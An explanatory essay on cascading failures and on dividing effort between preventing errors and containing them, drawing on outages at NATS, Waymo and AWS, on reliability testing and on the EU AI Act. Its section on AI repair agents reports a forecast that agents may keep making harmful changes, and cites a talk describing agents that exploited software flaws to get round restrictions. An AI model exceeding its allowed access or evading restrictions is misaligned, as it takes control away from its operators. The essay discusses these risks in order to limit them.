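Switching to a backup can repeat a failure if the backup receives the same input that caused it. On 28 August 2023 the system that processes flight plans for Britain's air traffic control received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two points with the same name, thousands of miles apart. According to the preliminary report by NATS, the company that runs the service, the software could not work out the British part of the route, so it stopped to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped too, all within seconds.

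As on Ariane 5, the backup ran the same software and received the same input. But here the backup failed after the primary, because it received the flight plan only once it had taken over. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which was much slower, and airlines cancelled or delayed flights for hundreds of thousands of passengers.

Stopping was reasonable if the alternative was to send controllers false data. It would have been better to set aside the one faulty plan and keep processing the others, as the claim-checking layer for AI agents removes a single claim and passes on the rest of the message. Someone would still have to deal with that plan promptly, because the aircraft would be on its way. Backup software written differently might also have handled the plan, though programmers working separately often make the same mistakes on the same difficult cases.

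Waymo's robotaxis caused a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed. Stationary cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

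Each robotaxi was being cautious when it sent a request, but the cars all relied on the same limited staff. Suppose 50 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 100 a minute. If 500 cars each ask once every ten minutes, 50 requests arrive a minute and the cars hardly wait. If a power cut makes each car ask every two minutes, 250 requests arrive a minute and the backlog grows by 150 a minute. Cars waiting in junctions then slow the traffic around them, including other robotaxis.

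Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce requests for help, but it also removes a human check in some situations where the software was unsure. Cars could instead pull over before asking for help, if they can find space. Staff could also prioritize cars that are blocking junctions or emergency vehicles.

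### Getting going again

Load shedding by priority keeps the most important work going when a system cannot do all of it. During its October outage, AWS delayed Lambda tasks that could wait so that it could serve customers who needed an immediate answer, then cleared the postponed work later. Operators have to set priorities in advance because every customer will say that their work is urgent. Shedding must also reduce the quantity that is causing the problem, as the Iberian blackout showed.

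Reconnecting everything at once can cause a second failure. NERC warns that a large block of data-centre demand must also return gradually, because the grid needs time to increase generation and adjust voltage. Similarly, during AWS's recovery, engineers kept limits on requests for hours after the original fault had gone, so customers still got errors while the system caught up.

Having recovery paths that don't depend on the same parts also helps. After the Iberian blackout, operators restarted some Spanish plants without outside power and brought in electricity from France and Morocco. POWER reports that several local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and that operators restored those regions from neighbouring ones. If they had relied on local restarts alone, the blackout would probably have lasted longer.

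Recovery paths are hard to test realistically. Spain's competition and energy regulator warned in October 2026 that the process for restoring supply had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A complete test would require a blackout, so operators can test only individual plants and regions. Software companies can test recovery more easily because they can build a copy of a system and break it. AWS said it would add tests of the lease-recovery process that had failed. These tests should catch the same problem if it returns but may not reveal a different one.

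### AI agents that repair live systems

Software companies could give some of this recovery work to AI agents. The engineer Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, argues that agents should respond to alerts first, investigate, fix what they can, and call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already collected. The strongest reason is speed, since AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the outage to the empty address record, and a program that can read many logs at once might have found it sooner.

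In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about the one they can't. He thinks an agent may then keep trying and make the system worse, whereas Tane assumes it will call for help. The people who eventually step in would have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein cites a talk by OpenAI about security incidents in which agents exploited unknown software flaws to get round restrictions. He thinks better models may be harder to predict because their behaviour becomes more complex without becoming more human.

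This is a forecast, and Hochstein describes no outage that happened this way, but the mechanisms are familiar. Repeating a failed repair is a kind of retry, and two agents repairing the same system could conflict as the two copies of AWS's program did. For example, one agent might restart slow servers while the other sends them more traffic because they have just come back.

Agents could reduce the total loss even if they occasionally cause a terrible outage. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and people take an hour to fix each, or 6,000 minutes in total. Agents fix 90 of them in 5 minutes each. They hand over another 9, which take 70 minutes each because the agents spend 10 minutes on them first. These 99 incidents last 1,080 minutes, so the agents save time unless the last incident lasts more than 4,920 minutes, or 82 hours. If that incident affects ten times as many customers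 as usual, about 8 hours is enough to cancel the savings. A company therefore cannot judge its agents by how many incidents they fix.

Limits on the agents would make the worst case less likely. A company could let them investigate freely but allow only one to make changes at a time. It could also record every change, stop the agents after two failed repairs, and restrict them to actions that people can undo, such as moving traffic back to an earlier version of a program. Staff need a way to turn off all the agents at once that does not depend on the failed system. These limits would sometimes stop an agent whose third attempt would have worked. They also leave the hardest incidents to people, who will have had less practice if agents handle the routine ones.

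## Preventing errors or containing them: dividing the effort

Someone with a fixed budget can spend the next dollar on making errors rarer, stopping them from spreading, or reducing the loss from each failure. The expected yearly loss is the expected number of errors per year, times the average number of failures per error, times the average loss per failure. If the propagation ratio R stays below 1, the average number of failures per error is 1/(1 − R).

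Suppose a company's ordering system makes 100 errors a year, R is 0.6 and each failure costs $1,000. The yearly loss is $250,000. The company can buy any of the following for $20,000 a year each.

| Measure | Effect | Saving if bought first | Saving if bought last |
|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 20% fewer errors | $50,000 | $27,000 |
| Partitions | R falls from 0.6 to 0.45 | $68,000 | $41,000 |
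| Backups | Each failure costs 25% less | $62,500 | $36,000 |

The company should start with partitions. Each purchase makes the others less valuable because it leaves less loss to prevent, but here each of the three is worth its price even if bought last.

Whether to favour prevention or containment depends heavily on R, the average number of further errors each error causes. Cutting the number of initial errors by 1 percent always cuts the expected loss by 1 percent. Cutting R by 1 percent cuts the expected loss by about R/(1 − R) percent, which is 4 percent when R is 0.8 but 0.25 percent when R is 0.2. The two cuts have the same effect when R is 0.5. Dobson and his colleagues measured an average R of about 0.28 for power lines, so a utility that wants fewer outages overall should probably favour prevention, unless lowering R is much cheaper. A utility worried about rare, very large blackouts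 has more reason to spend on containment, because R rises to about 0.75 in long cascades.

Designers face the same choice when they decide how accurate a machine-learning component has to be. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the accuracy target as a compromise between the cost of collecting data, the errors that remain and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the design. Accuracy usually becomes more expensive as it improves. For example, if each halving of the errors takes ten times as much data, cutting errors to a quarter takes a hundred times as much.

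Containment can also encourage people to take risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that managers launched the Challenger space shuttle in cold weather partly because a second rubber seal backed up the first. When the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too.

### When prevention wins

Suppose a hospital robot prepares 100,000 doses a year and gets ten wrong, and each wrong dose does $50,000 of harm within minutes. The errors have separate causes, so R is close to zero. An alarm that stops the robot after a patient reacts badly would save almost nothing, because the harm is already done and the next dose would probably have been correct. Labeling the ingredients more clearly would save $250,000 a year if it halved the number of errors.

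Prevention also has an advantage when errors spread faster than anyone can detect them. Suppose a faulty setting spreads among 10,000 machines and the number affected doubles every second. All of them fail within about 14 seconds. If staff need a minute to respond, cutting that to 30 seconds saves nothing, while cutting it to 10 seconds saves about 90 percent of the machines. Spending on faster response therefore has no benefit until the response time falls below about 14 seconds, but halving the number of errors halves the loss immediately. Partitions would still help, because they don't depend on detection.

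The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a case of successful prevention. It covers the watertightness of submarine hulls and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. According to Leveson and colleagues, no submarine was lost through a failure of hull integrity in the programme's first 45 years. They doubt that most companies could copy it. The programme has a narrow aim that rarely conflicts with the Navy's other goals, and the Navy has no competitors to undercut it.

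### When containment wins

Engineers can remove a cause of errors only if they know about it. Suppose a company's purchasing agent makes 12 costly errors a year. Eight are of familiar kinds, such as ordering twice, and cost $5,000 each. The other four are different every time and cost $100,000 each. Tests that eliminate all the familiar kinds would save $40,000 a year. A cap that stops the agent after $20,000 of unplanned spending would reduce the annual cost of the other four from $400,000 to $80,000, saving $320,000, even though nobody knows in advance what those errors will be. If both measures cost the same, the cap is the better investment unless stopping the agent when nothing is wrong costs the company more than $280,000 a year.

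Unfamiliar errors are especially likely in what the National Academies call open worlds, such as public roads, where new kinds of vehicle and object keep appearing. Designers can add software that detects new objects, but it may miss one that differs from the training examples in a way that those examples did not differ from one another. Engineers can measure how often the software misses new objects set aside for testing, but they cannot check before deployment whether the objects it encounters later will be similar to the test objects.

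A system can limit damage even when it cannot identify an object. If a car's software cannot tell what is 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down, which gives its sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. The drawback is a slower trip when the object turns out to be harmless.

### How much testing can prove

Testing can rule out high failure rates but not very low ones. If a system has a failure rate of p per trial, its chance of completing N trials without failing is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ, which drops to 5 percent when p × N is about 3. After N trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N.

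*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that its cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Even cars with a tenth of the human drivers' death rate would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one death over that distance. With one death, the company would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

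Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, in which about 96 deaths would be expected.

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, about as far as the simpler test requires, and it was adding about 50 million a quarter. This does not settle the question of deaths, because the test also requires that nobody died and that the software's failure rate stayed the same. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that the company has not driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately.

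The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Waymo made this comparison itself, but Clubic also reports that an institute of American car insurers found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles.

Miles driven are poor evidence about failures that affect many cars at once. San Francisco's robotaxis may have driven thousands of miles during the power cut of December 2025, but those miles amount to only one test of how the fleet handles a power cut.

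Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses driving as the only evidence of safety. Critics replied that developers also have simulations, design reviews and tests of individual parts. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes how conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with records of safe driving, without assumptions that would overstate safety.

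For example, suppose earlier evidence makes engineers 90 percent confident that a car has at most 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To be cautious, they assume that if they are wrong, the car is only just worse than a human driver, which is the hardest case to detect. They would then need about 75 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If they started only 50 percent confident, they would need about 300 million miles, so the method helps only if the earlier evidence is good.

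Safe driving in one city is also only partial evidence of safety in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the method to this problem by adding what engineers know about how the two settings compare, for example in traffic and weather.

### Software that almost never fails

The requirements for aircraft software are far stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Ten thousand copies running at the same time would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

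Extrapolating from earlier improvements doesn't help enough. As engineers removed bugs from one test program, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

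Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many protective devices act rarely, so testing them can be more practical than testing the systems they protect.

Suppose a machine must cause harm at most once in 10 million hours. Showing this directly would take 30 million hours of testing without a failure. But the machine also meets the target if it makes a dangerous error at most once in 10,000 hours and a separate guard misses at most one such error in 1,000. Testing the machine's error rate takes 30,000 hours, and testing the guard takes 3,000 simulated errors.

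This is a strong argument for containment, but it holds only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the machine fails than at other times. Butler and Finelli argue that tests cannot show that very reliable programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs share mistakes. The simulated errors also have to resemble the real ones.

### What a proof can replace

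A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. It can replace a great deal of testing of the program's logic. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it, for example by limiting how many parts interact.

A proof cannot show that the specification is right. The Ariane 5 code would have passed a proof that used Ariane 4's speeds, although a proof that allowed for the new rocket's speeds would have exposed the number that was too large for its format.

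The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in a similar way. According to Leveson and colleagues, vibration signals from the unfolding legs caused the software to register a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications, so a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the crash.

Large neural networks are also hard to prove correct because nobody has written an exact mathematical definition of what makes an image contain a car. The National Academies also write that current proof methods do not scale to such networks, so engineers depend on testing. Proofs are therefore more useful for small containment devices, such as a spending cap or a rule that no program may write to another customer's data. Engineers can prove that the cap works without understanding the AI agent it limits.

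### The dispute over whether accidents are inevitable

If Perrow is right that some systems will always have accidents, that is a reason to invest in containment or not to build those systems at all. His claim rests partly on an organisational dilemma. As Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024), tightly coupled systems need central control because small failures escalate quickly, while complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand them. Perrow thought no organisation could fully do both.

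The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons and documented many near misses. He argued that backups can make a system more complex and so undermine the safety they are meant to provide. Amazon's outage in October 2025 fits this argument because it began when two of three redundant programs interfered with each other.

Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied by studying *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. Their examples include air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, summarise how these organisations avoid Perrow's dilemma. The organisations set goals and train people centrally but let front-line staff make decisions. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing.

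Leveson and colleagues criticise both sides. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airline accidents are rare. He rated manufacturing much safer, although it includes oil refineries, which often have accidents. He also admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly from their accident records, which would make the theory circular.

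The evidence for high-reliability organisations has a different weakness. Researchers chose them because they had good records, so the studies can't show that the organisations' practices caused those records. Leveson and colleagues argue that these organisations were also loosely coupled. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can postpone flights in bad weather. A sailor can safely stop a landing because there is little other traffic, but at a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards a plane taking off from another runway.

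Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. Designers first list the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Everyone from software engineers to regulators then needs the authority and information to maintain those conditions. Leveson and colleagues favour removing hazards at the start, and consider backups and protective devices among the least effective and most expensive safety measures. But they also recommend containing errors by loosening the connections between parts.

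In a simulation of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent and made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety saved time and money by avoiding rework. A simulation of one programme is modest evidence that prevention pays for itself.

Ding thinks the dispute starts too late in a system's life. Militaries often write detailed requirements, hand them to a contractor and let operators try the software only when it is nearly finished, when changes are expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents, which found that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of decisions relevant to safety while developing the initial concept.

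Ding's clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that the accident was not inevitable, but that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. The second conclusion seems too strong, because regular restarts would have contained the error without any new code if someone had told the crews how often to restart.

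Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy summarise, suggest that both theories can be right at different times. An organisation may begin with careful procedures, but a good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually stop following the procedures. They are then unprepared for an emergency that demands close coordination. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that an accident can be inevitable in theory without mattering in practice. A system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident each year will eventually have one if it runs indefinitely, but the chance over a 40-year life is only 0.4 percent. Managers need an estimate of that yearly chance to divide a budget, and none of these theories provides one.

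### Error budgets and deliberate failures

Google's error budget halts new releases once too many requests have failed. A service with a target of 99.9 percent can be completely down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Halving the number of outages through prevention saves as much of the budget as halving their length through containment. But the budget leaves out losses in other companies' systems, so a team that looks only at its budget may put too little effort into containing long outages.

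Software companies also cause failures on purpose to test their protections. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. Engineers usually start such experiments on a small share of traffic, compare it with the rest, and stop if customers notice a problem. Google plans outages of Chubby for a similar purpose.

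Causing failures deliberately produces evidence that normal operation doesn't. If a backup is needed only once in ten years, engineers learn little about its reliability by waiting. If they cause a failure that requires it every week for a year and it works every time, the 3/N rule supports a failure rate below about 6 percent. This estimate covers only the kinds of failure they cause, which excludes any they haven't thought of.

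### What standards and laws require

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, while acknowledging that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a *safety case*, which supports every claim about safety with evidence and reasoning. Developers can combine tests with proofs and containment measures in a safety case, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

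The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both accuracy and containment for what it calls high-risk systems. Under Article 9, providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and as much resilience to errors as possible, which providers may achieve through backups and fail-safe plans. Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt a system, for example with a stop button. None of these articles sets a numerical limit on errors or on how far a failure may spread.

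According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) adds that AI in products under the EU's machinery law no longer falls directly under the high-risk rules.

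The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical details. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators will presume that a provider who follows the published standards complies with the matching parts of the Act. Those standards may therefore affect how companies divide their effort more than the Act itself does. Systems on the market before the deadlines will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so some systems with weak containment could stay in use for years.

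Rules for critical services put more emphasis on containment. Power-grid planners commonly follow the *N−1 rule*, under which the grid must keep working after it loses any single line, generator or transformer. The rule offers less protection when many parts fail together, as Virginia's data centres did when they all disconnected. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms since January 2025 to plan for recovery and to consider how much they depend on individual technology suppliers. Firms selected by regulators must also simulate attacks on their live systems at least every three years.
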